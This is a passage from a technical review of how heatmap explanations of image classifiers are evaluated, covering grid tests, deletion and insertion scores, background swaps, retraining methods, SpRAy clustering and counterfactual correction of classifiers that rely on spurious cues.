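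Plain gradients, integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and LRP were almost perfect on DiFull. This was easy to achieve, since the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. In the ordinary grid game, all except LRP did poorly when used to explain the network down to the pixels. Their positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. LRP did well, but its results depended heavily on which of its rules Rao and colleagues used.

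They also found that part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage comes from explaining only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer. When integrated gradients started from the same layer, it located the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM. Blurring the pixel-level heatmaps from integrated gradients also helped, and on one network a very wide blur made them better than Grad-CAM's. But a heatmap blurred that widely could not locate a copyright line in the corner of a photograph.

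Both versions of the game count the whole cell as right, so neither tests whether a heatmap correctly separates a boat from the water behind it. A heatmap that highlights only the boat gets full marks even if the network used only the water. Grid tests avoid penalising faithful heatmaps of classifiers that rely on context, but they cannot show that a method would reveal this reliance.

### Networks with weights set by hand

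In all these designs, training determines what the network uses within the permitted region. Zhang, Li and colleagues removed this uncertainty by choosing the network's weights instead of training it. Their main network takes an image with patches of several colours on a plain background and outputs which colour covers the most pixels.

It does this with the same operations as an ordinary convolutional network. To recognise a value N, it first uses a building block that outputs 1 for every whole number x above N and 0 for the rest:

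above(x, N) = max(0, x − N) − max(0, x − N − 1)

Subtracting above(x, N) from above(x, N − 1) leaves 1 only if x equals N. The network makes this comparison for a pixel's red, green and blue values and combines the results:

colour match = max(0, red match + green match + blue match − 2)

A pixel with all three values correct gives 3 − 2 = 1, and a pixel with only two correct gives 0. Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters equally and the background does not matter, so the correct heatmap is known for every pixel.

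The team scored heatmaps by combining precision (the energy score for the patches) with recall (how fully the heatmap covers them). A method passed if the combined score was at least 0.5.

Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background colour, which was only slightly lighter than black. The method multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the accumulated gradient, so background pixels can receive a score when the baseline is wrong. LIME's result depended on how the software divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often failed to distinguish evidence for a colour from evidence against it. Grad-CAM passed when the team considered only positive evidence and blurred the reference to allow for the method's low resolution.

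Zhang, Li and colleagues treat the test as a way to find faults in explanation methods. A single failure is enough to show that a method isn't faithful for all networks of this type, but passing on one network is much weaker evidence that it is.

### How the rankings compare with ordinary localisation tests

Grad-CAM is the clearest example of how much the choice of test matters. It scored 89.01% in the ordinary pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2012, where the objects are large, but had the lowest energy score in CLEVR-XAI.

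| Method | Objects pasted on scenes | CLEVR-XAI energy score | Grid with disconnected cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Highest contrast of the heatmap methods | 0.09 | Also highlights the disconnected copy |
| Gradient | Low contrast, but rarely misled by an irrelevant dog | 0.49 | Almost perfect |
| Integrated gradients | Often highlights an irrelevant dog | 0.71 | Almost perfect |
| Guided Backprop | Changes little between networks | 0.58 | Almost perfect |
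| LRP | – | 0.85 | Almost perfect |

Yang and Kim did not test LRP. In Zhang and colleagues' 2016 pointing game, plain gradients beat LRP on PASCAL VOC with GoogleNet, but in CLEVR-XAI, LRP was far ahead. This may be partly because the two studies used different LRP rules. Excitation Backprop, which CLEVR-XAI treats as one particular set of LRP rules, did well in both. A name such as "LRP" or "integrated gradients" therefore doesn't identify a method precisely enough to apply a ranking from one study to another.

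The results disagree partly because the tests measure different things. BAM's objects are large, and its contrast score measures whether the heatmap changes when the network's task changes, which suits Grad-CAM. CLEVR-XAI requires exact outlines of objects that are often small, a task that does not suit Grad-CAM. The BAM result is probably more relevant to someone who suspects that a classifier uses the whole sky, while CLEVR-XAI is closer to the problem of finding a small mark on an X-ray.

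### Whether artificial tests predict behaviour on natural images

Each of these designs gives up some realism to make the model's evidence more certain. Pasted dogs have sharp edges, CLEVR scenes contain only a few kinds of shape, and a network that counts coloured pixels is much simpler than one that recognises tumours. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their shapes lack the variety of natural scenes. Even Zhou and colleagues, who used real photographs, had to make the labels partly or wholly random, so recognising birds did little to help their networks predict the labels. Real classifiers usually use a contextual cue together with the object, as the horse classifier did.

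Yang and Kim accept that success on BAM does not guarantee correct heatmaps for natural photographs. They argue that BAM is an easier test, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones too. This is persuasive when the failure comes from how the method works. Grad-CAM also averages gradients over the whole image for natural photographs, so it could highlight a second dog that the classifier did not use. The argument is weaker when the failure depends on the test images. Grad-CAM has difficulty with small spheres, but it might still be able to show that a classifier relies on a large area of water.

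Zhang, Li and colleagues also applied their methods to an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, where DeepSHAP again assigned opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Changing the baseline of integrated gradients changed which object it highlighted. These are individual examples whose correct heatmaps are unknown, but they match the team's findings in the controlled setting. Rao and colleagues found similar trends across seven networks trained on natural photographs.

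Zhou and colleagues suggest a more practical answer, which they call a dry run. Before explaining a real classifier, its developers plant a cue in their own data, train a network that has to use it, and check that their chosen explanation method highlights it. A hospital could do this with its own X-rays and a small marker in one corner. The images, the type of network and the size of the cue would then be close to those found in practice. If the method missed the planted marker, a heatmap of the real classifier that highlighted no such cue would give little reassurance. Even a method that found the marker could miss a fainter trace, such as the effect of a particular scanner on every pixel.

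## Tests that alter the image and watch the prediction

Planting a cue shows whether an explanation method can find that cue, but not which parts of an image an ordinary classifier relies on. Other tests need neither a planted cue nor an annotation. The experimenter alters the image where the heatmap is highest and measures how much the prediction changes. If a boat classifier relies on water, removing the water should lower its score for "boat" more than removing the boat.

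Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the most common of these tests, deletion and insertion, in *RISE*. They wanted tests that would not penalise a heatmap for highlighting the road when a classifier uses the road to recognise a car.

### Deletion, insertion and IROF

Deletion starts with the original photograph. The experimenter ranks the pixels by their heatmap scores, sets the highest-ranked batch to a constant value such as black, and records the classifier's new probability for the class. This continues batch by batch until the whole image is black. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. With K equal steps, where p₀ is the original probability and p_k the probability after step k, it is

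area = (p₀/2 + p₁ + … + p_(K−1) + p_K/2) / K

A lower score is better, because removing the evidence the classifier uses should make the probability fall early.

Insertion starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels, beginning with the highest-ranked. The score uses the same formula, but higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used blur here because restoring pixels on a plain canvas can create misleading shapes, such as an oval patch that might look like a balloon. They did not use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

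Restoring pixels from most to least important (insertion) produces the same images, in reverse order, as deleting them from least to most important, if both use the same fill. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use this to show that the two procedures are equivalent. Standard deletion removes the most important pixels first, and researchers usually choose a different fill for each test, so deletion and insertion can give conflicting results.

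Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, proposed removing whole regions, because neighbouring pixels often carry the same information and losing one of them changes little. Software first divides the photograph into segments that follow its visible structure. The experimenter ranks the segments by their average heatmap score and replaces them, one after another, with the average colour of the dataset. The IROF score is the area above the curve, after dividing every probability by the original one:

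IROF = 1 − (area under the curve / p₀)

A higher score is better. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains how IROF and deletion can favour different methods. A method that finds a few pixels whose removal disrupts the network may do well in deletion but poorly in IROF, while one that finds the right regions may do the opposite.

### A worked example with a source tag

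Suppose a photograph consists of four equal regions: a source tag, a horse, a fence and sky. A context-reliant classifier computes the probability of "horse" as

p = 0.05 + 0.70 × tag + 0.15 × horse + 0.05 × fence

where each word stands for 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is not. One heatmap ranks the regions in the order tag, horse, fence, sky. The other ranks them horse, fence, sky, tag. The table shows the probability after each step.

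| Regions removed or restored | Deletion, tag first | Deletion, horse first | Insertion, tag first | Insertion, horse first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The deletion score for the heatmap on the tag is (0.475 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025)/4 = 0.225. The same method gives the other scores.

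| Test | Heatmap on the tag | Heatmap on the horse | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| Deletion | 0.225 | 0.700 | Lower |
| Insertion | 0.775 | 0.300 | Higher |
| IROF | 0.76 | 0.26 | Higher |

The heatmap on the tag scores better than the one on the horse in the three tests that alter the image, but worse in the pointing game. Lapuschkin and colleagues in effect carried out the first step of a deletion test when they edited the real tag out of a photograph.

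The result is less clear when either of two cues is enough for the classifier. Suppose the probability is 0.95 whenever the tag or the horse is visible, and 0.05 otherwise. Removing only the tag then leaves the probability at 0.95, so a heatmap that ranks the tag first and the horse last gets a poor deletion score. The same heatmap scores very well on insertion, because adding the tag alone raises the probability to 0.95. Deletion is therefore better at showing whether a heatmap includes all the evidence, and insertion is better at showing whether the highest-ranked part is enough for the prediction.

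A good score in any of these tests means that the heatmap matches the model, but the model may still rely on the wrong evidence. The heatmap on the tag scores well because it shows the classifier's fault, and a heatmap on the horse would get the same 0.225 if the classifier relied on the horse as much. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) likewise warns that a faithful heatmap of a medical scan may be of little clinical use if the model relies on a misleading cue.

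### Swapping the background

Altering an image can also test the model directly, without a heatmap. In deletion, the heatmap determines which pixels the experimenter removes, so a poor score is evidence against the heatmap. If the experimenter instead covers or replaces the whole background, the change in accuracy is evidence about the classifier. The experiment that covered the lungs tested COVID-19 networks directly, and their performance didn't change. Such tests often need outlines of the objects, but only to decide what to change, without assuming that the evidence lies inside them.

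Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a widely used set of background swaps called ImageNet-9. It has nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test photographs each. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random one. Both versions contain rough edges and other traces of pasting, so comparing them largely isolates the effect of the background:

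background gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random backgrounds

The table shows results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on ImageNet photographs from the nine classes. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% | 96.3% |
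| Object on a same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background without the object | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the second relies much more on the background. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer categories nor more training images explained much of the difference.

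In the table, the ImageNet network loses about 20 points of accuracy between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, but it already loses about 14 of those points when the new background comes from the same class. The same-class backgrounds matter as a comparison because much of that 14-point loss probably comes from cutting and pasting.

Xiao and colleagues report that networks trained on the original photographs needed the background for about 35% of images. The networks classified these images correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. Pasting probably accounts for some of these failures too. The researchers also found that 87.5% of the objects could be paired with a background that made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because an object counts even if only one of many backgrounds misleads the network.

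Newer models still differ in how much they depend on the background. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found that vision transformers with advanced pretraining, such as DINOv2, did worse on ImageNet-9 than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own model, which learns to mask irrelevant parts of the image, had a gap of just 2.4 points. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) found that image-text training methods with similar accuracy on ordinary images differed in their sensitivity to background changes.

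Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background, all from COCO, and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers on the resulting images. He used half of the classifiers to find the hardest way to pair each kind of object with a different background, then tested that pairing on the other half with new photographs. To check whether pasting itself affected the predictions, he also pasted each object back onto its own background. A classifier passed this check if its net change was at most 8 correct answers in 800, and 14 of the 20 classifiers in the second half did. Those 14 had an average accuracy of 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one.

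Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of this drop. The table shows, in percentage points, how some backgrounds changed the accuracy of the classifiers that Li used to choose the pairing, compared with the same objects on flat grey.

| Object | Sky | Clouds | Sea | Grass | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −5.5 | −4.2 | −36.5 | −44.1 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −1.3 | −21.4 | −18.9 | −6.5 |
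| Dog | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −2.1 |

These classifiers did slightly better on grey than on sky, so they did not need sky to recognise an aeroplane. The buildings and grass more likely provided evidence for another label or made the aeroplane harder to pick out. A drop after a background swap can therefore mean that the classifier lost a helpful cue or that the new background introduced a misleading one. The dogs also show that an average over all objects can hide large differences between classes.

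Swapping backgrounds can also help in training. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such images rose by 17.3 points, but its accuracy on the original photographs fell somewhat. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates the swaps, using a second network to separate the object from the background.

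### Altered images are unfamiliar to the classifier

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. The prediction may change because the classifier has lost its evidence or because it responds unpredictably to the black area. In their review of gradient-based methods, Wang and colleagues note that these two causes are hard to separate. Li and colleagues warned in 2020 that removing even unimportant pixels can greatly change the prediction.

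Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the fill matters. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant) and ran the deletion test with four ways of removing patches. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value. The fourth, attention masking, needs no fill because it excludes the patch from the transformer's calculations. The table gives the deletion scores for a random order and four of the explanation methods. Lower scores are better.

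| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With a black fill, which was darker than anything in the test scans, all four methods scored about the same as a random order. With attention masking, all four were clearly better than random. The team attributes the poor separation from random with black to the unfamiliar images it produced. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the two best scores with every fill, but the choice of fill changed which of them came first. The classifier was right for only 57% of the scans, and the result may differ for stronger models.

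Black fill also weakened IROF. Rieger and Hansen compared gradient heatmaps with a random choice of segments on 40 images. With average-colour fill, a difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance about four times in a million. With black fill, the corresponding probability was 12%, too high to show that the heatmaps were better than random.

The starting image and the size of the regions also affect the result. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that insertion favours spread-out heatmaps, which restore more of the secondary evidence, while deletion favours sharp ones. The paper prefers deletion because its most important steps happen close to the real photograph, whereas insertion starts far from it. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion also tended to favour broader heatmaps in models that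 outline objects, and advises against ranking methods by insertion alone.

The objection is probably less serious for a source tag than for water. Removing a tag changes perhaps 1% of the photograph, while removing the water under a boat can change half of it. But even a small fill can distort the result, since the classifier might respond to a black rectangle in the lower left corner as it would to another tag.

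Comparisons with simple orderings help to interpret a score. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* recommends a random order and the best order that a brute-force search can find. Rieger and Hansen added an edge detector. On photographs of skin disease, it had an IROF score of 30.3, compared with 25.7 for gradient maps, 29.2 for integrated gradients and 35.3 for the best method. A heatmap can therefore do fairly well without depending on the model, perhaps here because the edges of a skin lesion lie near the evidence.

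### Retraining after removal

One reply to the objection is to test a network that was trained on altered images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a way to do this called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The experimenter computes heatmaps for the whole dataset, removes the same share of top-ranked pixels from every image, and trains a new network on the result. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels must have contained information that the remaining ones cannot replace. The paper repeats the training five times for every heatmap method and every share of removed pixels.

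ROAR takes a lot of computation. Rieger and Hansen estimated that using it to test the methods in their study would take 241 days on eight graphics processors. *GANMEX* (2020) also points out that ROAR measures a series of new networks, so it indicates which features are informative in the dataset more than which ones the original network used.

For a Clever Hans predictor, that difference can reverse the result. Suppose a heatmap correctly highlights the source tag, and the experimenter removes the tag from every photograph and retrains. The new network can learn to recognise the horses instead, so its accuracy may hardly fall, and the correct heatmap then gets a poor score. The 2018 paper acknowledges a related limit, which is that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

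Images can retain enough information for classification after many of their pixels are removed. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when DeepSHAP, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation was used to choose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% were gone. Grad-CAM did better, and the paper suggests that its smoothness may have helped. Smoothing the heatmaps from the paper's own method brought its result close to Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry heatmaps.

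Removing pixels can even add information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. For example, the task might be to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. If a good heatmap leads the experimenter to black out the object, the black area still shows which side it was on, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap looks bad.

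In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on only the black-and-white masks that marked which pixels to remove. With masks from one explanation method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

### Filling the gaps more realistically

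Rong and colleagues tried to prevent the leak by making removed pixels hard to recognise. Their method, ROAD, replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and a little random noise:

new value = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12 + noise

If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 90, the new value is 80 + 30 = 110 before noise is added. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, a program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

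To see whether the new fill made the test more consistent, the researchers ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a constant fill and retraining, the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01). Among the four methods the researchers plotted, one came last in the first ranking and first in the second. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

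Retraining also became largely unnecessary. With the new fill, rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal. Testing one method took 33 seconds without retraining, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Skipping retraining also means the test examines the original network again, which matters for finding a Clever Hans predictor. The two orders of removal still disagreed somewhat, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the bias towards blurry heatmaps in ROAD too.

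Predictions can still respond misleadingly when removed pixels are replaced with a realistic fill. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled removed pixels from their surroundings and found that the prediction fell fastest at first for integrated gradients, but then levelled off. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, in which small changes to an image make a network's prediction wrong without removing what the image shows.

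More sophisticated software can also put back the cue that the experimenter wanted to remove. Xiao and colleagues avoided neural-network fills for this reason. A program trained on photographs of insects on flowers might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Similarly, a program that removes part of a lake will probably fill the gap with more water. If the boat classifier's prediction then stays the same, the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use water.

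Attention masking avoids having to choose a fill, but it works only with transformers, and a network that was never trained with missing patches may still respond oddly to them. None of these replacements is neutral for every image, so results that agree across several of them are better evidence than a good score with one.

The choice matters even more when an explanation method trains on the test itself. Møller and colleagues trained a network to produce heatmaps that maximise the area under the insertion curve. A high insertion score therefore shows that the training worked, but it is not an independent check of faithfulness. They also used other tests, including weight randomisation, which the method passed.

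## Finding context reliance that nobody knew about

If a heatmap passes a test that alters the image, a low localisation score can help people find a Clever Hans predictor without knowing what cue to look for.

### Flagging suspicious images

Li and colleagues turned this idea into a rule in 2020, because inspecting the heatmaps of a whole collection one by one takes too much work. The rule flags an image if it meets three conditions:

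confidence > θ₁, localisation < θ₂ and faithfulness > θ₃

The user chooses the thresholds θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. The first condition keeps images that the classifier labels confidently, and the second keeps those whose heatmap misses the annotated object. The third uses the insertion score to discard heatmaps whose highlighted regions don't help the classifier. In the earlier example with four regions, the heatmap on the source tag would meet all three conditions.

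The team applied the rule to Grad-CAM heatmaps of a ResNet-50 network on PASCAL VOC 2012 and COCO. In the flagged photographs they showed, the network used a horse or motorbike to recognise a person, the court to recognise a tennis racket, the player's outfit to recognise a baseball glove, and the poles to recognise skis. They then looked for errors that this reliance on context should cause, and found a photograph of a riderless motorbike in which the network predicted "person". That error makes the explanation more believable, though the team did not cover the motorbikes to see whether the prediction changed.

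They also did not report how many flagged images were false alarms, and there are reasons to expect some. Grad-CAM missed the object in about a quarter of cases, averaged over two collections and two networks, and some of those misses probably came from its coarse grid. If a heatmap peaks just beside a person, the insertion test restores the person soon afterwards. The image can then count as a miss and still get a high insertion score, even though the network used the person. The insertion test also creates images unfamiliar to the network. In one of the team's examples, restoring a few more pixels raised the probability of "aeroplane" from almost zero to almost one. A flagged image is therefore a reason to test the suspected cue experimentally.

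The rule also misses context reliance when a classifier uses both the motorbike and the rider but the heatmap peaks on the rider. It works only on annotated collections.

### Grouping heatmaps with SpRAy

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in 2019. It sorts a classifier's heatmaps into groups without needing annotations, so a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures.

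The user first computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class and shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size. A program then measures how similar they are. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the similarity of two heatmaps:

s = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the heatmaps (the square root of the sum of their squared differences), and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If σ is 1, two heatmaps at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and two at a distance of 3 have a similarity of 0.01. The program can keep just the links between each heatmap and its nearest neighbours.

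The next step, spectral clustering, looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The program computes the eigenvalues of the matrix

L = I − D⁻¹S

where S contains the similarities, D has each heatmap's total similarity on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Suppose two heatmaps highlight a source tag and two highlight a horse, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. Leaving out each heatmap's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. Real groups overlap, so the small eigenvalues are only close to zero, but a large gap still suggests distinct groups. A person then looks at the heatmaps and photographs in each group and decides whether the classifier's strategy makes sense.

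For the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs, SpRAy separated four strategies:

- recognising the horse and its rider
- recognising the source tag in upright photographs
- recognising wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- recognising the source tag in wide photographs

The tag probably formed two groups because resizing upright and wide heatmaps to the same shape made it look different in each. A group therefore corresponds to a pattern in the heatmaps, and several groups can share one cue.

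SpRAy also revealed that the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two classifiers, relied on a cue the team had missed when they inspected heatmaps of all twenty classes by hand. For aeroplanes, the eigenvalues had large gaps, and one group of heatmaps highlighted the borders of the pictures. The padding that made aeroplane photographs square was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding. Nobody could have found this cue by looking through the original photographs, because the team added the padding when preparing them.

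These successes involved cues in fixed places. In their 2026 study, Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on harder cases, using five classification tasks:

| Task | Misleading cue |
|---|---|
| Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour tint that differs between two hospitals |
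| Is an ovarian follicle at an early or a growing stage? | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, with the cue distributed differently, and used the follicle images as they were. In four of the nine resulting datasets, SpRAy did not separate images with and without the cue well enough for them to use its groups as labels. Gender was difficult because it combines many features of a face. The datasets were also small, and the rarest combinations of class and cue had only 8 of the 800 training images.

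Even the successful cases sometimes required extensive tuning of the layer, the number of eigenvalues and the clustering method. Delzer and Bender knew the cue and doubted that someone who did not could have found the same groups. Labelling every image is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so SpRAy might still have given a useful hint in some of the failed cases.

### Whether people notice the evidence

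Both methods end with a person looking at heatmaps, so they depend on people recognising bad evidence and acting on it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 54 participants in 2020, as part of the study that placed animals on fixed backgrounds. Each participant played a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether they would recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

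The table shows the median ratings for a normal model and two faulty ones.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with a misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad heatmaps, participants trusted the background-reliant model less than the normal one, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, the two models had the same median rating. For all three methods, most participants said the background-reliant model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but many did not consider this a sufficient reason to reject the model.

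Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because those models made wrong predictions. Judging a model by its predictions does not help with a Clever Hans predictor whose answers are right. Adebayo and colleagues add that participants may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise dog breeds themselves, and might behave differently in a field they don't know.

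The results are less encouraging than those of the wolf and husky experiment, in which most of the students who had trusted the classifier stopped trusting it after seeing the explanations. Those students knew some machine learning, and the LIME explanations showed a few patches of snow, which are easier to interpret than a noisy gradient map. In both studies the cue was an ordinary background that anyone could name once they had seen it, so we cannot infer from either result how often people would recognise a faint trace of a scanner.

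### Cues without a location

Some cues have no particular place in the image, so even a perfectly faithful heatmap cannot highlight them. Bender and colleagues list faults that heatmaps can miss, including sensitivity to an object's size or position, to the colour profile and to the absence of a feature.

Suppose a classifier detects cancer by the average redness of a tissue image. If the image has 100 equally red pixels and the score is 0.6, each pixel contributes 0.006, so a faithful heatmap is flat. If an annotated tumour covers 40 of the pixels, it gets 40% of the heatmap's total, the same as its share of the area, so its lift is exactly 1. An explanation method that has failed could produce the same heatmap. If the tumour is slightly redder than the rest, the heatmap's highest point lies on it, which counts as a hit in the pointing game.

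In the follicle images, the object's own size is a cue of this kind. Biologists distinguish the two stages by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are usually larger.

| Stage | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

A classifier that used only size would get 1,235 of the 1,507 images (82%) right. Its heatmaps could highlight the follicle in every image, so it would pass a localisation test and the three-part rule would never flag it.

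Computing the heatmap in a deeper layer can help, because the scores there belong to internal features of the network instead of pixels, and cues that overlap in the image may activate different features. Delzer and Bender show a SpRAy analysis of handwritten zeros, half of them red and the rest white like the other digits. The zeros formed two clear groups, one classified by colour and the other by shape. However, people cannot read scores from a deeper layer as a picture.

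Another option is to change what the heatmap assigns scores to. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that divided a prediction among spatial frequencies, which correspond to coarse and fine patterns across the whole image. This showed that a model responded to whether software had smoothed the jagged edges in its images, a difference in image quality that has no single location.

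### A dictionary of concepts

Schnake and colleagues extend this approach to any collection of patterns that people can interpret. Their method, DictXAI, writes an image x as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary:

x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + remainder

Each d is a pattern, such as a pen stroke, and each α indicates how strongly it appears. The remainder makes the sum exact, so the classifier receives the same image as before. In the simplest version, the score for a pattern is the drop in the classifier's output f when that pattern is removed:

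R_j = f(x) − f(x − α_j d_j)

In one of their examples, a network had to tell narrow spikes from wide ones in heart recordings. The width of a spike, like the size of a follicle, is not a location. LRP highlighted the tall parts of the signal, which showed little about how the network told the two classes apart. With a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms of different widths and shapes, the scores differed systematically between narrow and wide spikes.

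The team also tested whether the dictionary could help remove a Clever Hans cue. They added a mark to every handwritten 6 in a training set, trained networks on that set, and then deleted the dictionary patterns that overlapped most with the mark. For all three kinds of mark, new networks trained on the cleaned images came within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained on images that were never marked. The best results required removing 1.0% to 5.8% of the patterns, compared with 5.7% to 9.6% of the pixels when the team used LRP.

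These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever amount of removal gave the highest accuracy on the test images. More importantly, the team chose the patterns using a mask that showed where the mark was. The experiment is good evidence that a dictionary can separate a mark from a digit, but it doesn't test whether anyone would have discovered the mark.

### Generated counterexamples

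A heatmap leaves people to guess which property of the highlighted area matters to the classifier. Counterfactual images can show them. An image generator alters a photograph as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer, and a person compares the two versions to see what changed. Because the generator can change any visible property, the comparison can reveal reliance on a colour tint or an object's size as well as on a mark in a corner.

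Bender and colleagues use a generator called SCE, which changes the image step by step towards the other class and uses a diffusion model, trained on similar images, to keep it realistic. It is designed to change only one feature at a time. If the user requests several counterfactuals for the same photograph, SCE avoids repeating earlier changes, so the set can reveal more than one cue.

For a classifier meant to recognise smiles, one counterfactual darkened the watermark but did not change the mouth. For the follicle classifier, the generator changed the follicle's size, and for the blond-hair classifier it added or removed makeup.

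The team's correction method, CFKD, uses these images as new training data. A teacher, such as a doctor or another domain expert, decides whether each altered image really belongs to the new class. If a face still isn't smiling, CFKD adds the image, which still has its darker watermark, to the training set with the label "not smiling". Retraining on many such images weakens the link between watermark and smile. The teacher does not need to know about the watermark in advance.

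The result depends heavily on the generator. The table compares four generators by classifier accuracy after correction, averaged over four groups: images with and without the cue in each of the two classes. A classifier that follows only the cue scores 50% on this measure. Before correction, the scores were about 51% for squares and smiles and 55% for tissue.

| Dataset | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
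|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiles | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Tissue | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

Correction with the three older generators did not improve the tissue classifier. Someone who looked only at the images from these generators could have missed the colour tint.

In most of these experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the misleading correlation. Nobody would have such data for a cue they did not know about. Human teachers also improved the classifier, but the team tested them only on the squares, with a weaker correlation. So there is only limited evidence that people can find and correct unknown cues this way.

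### Agents that test hypotheses

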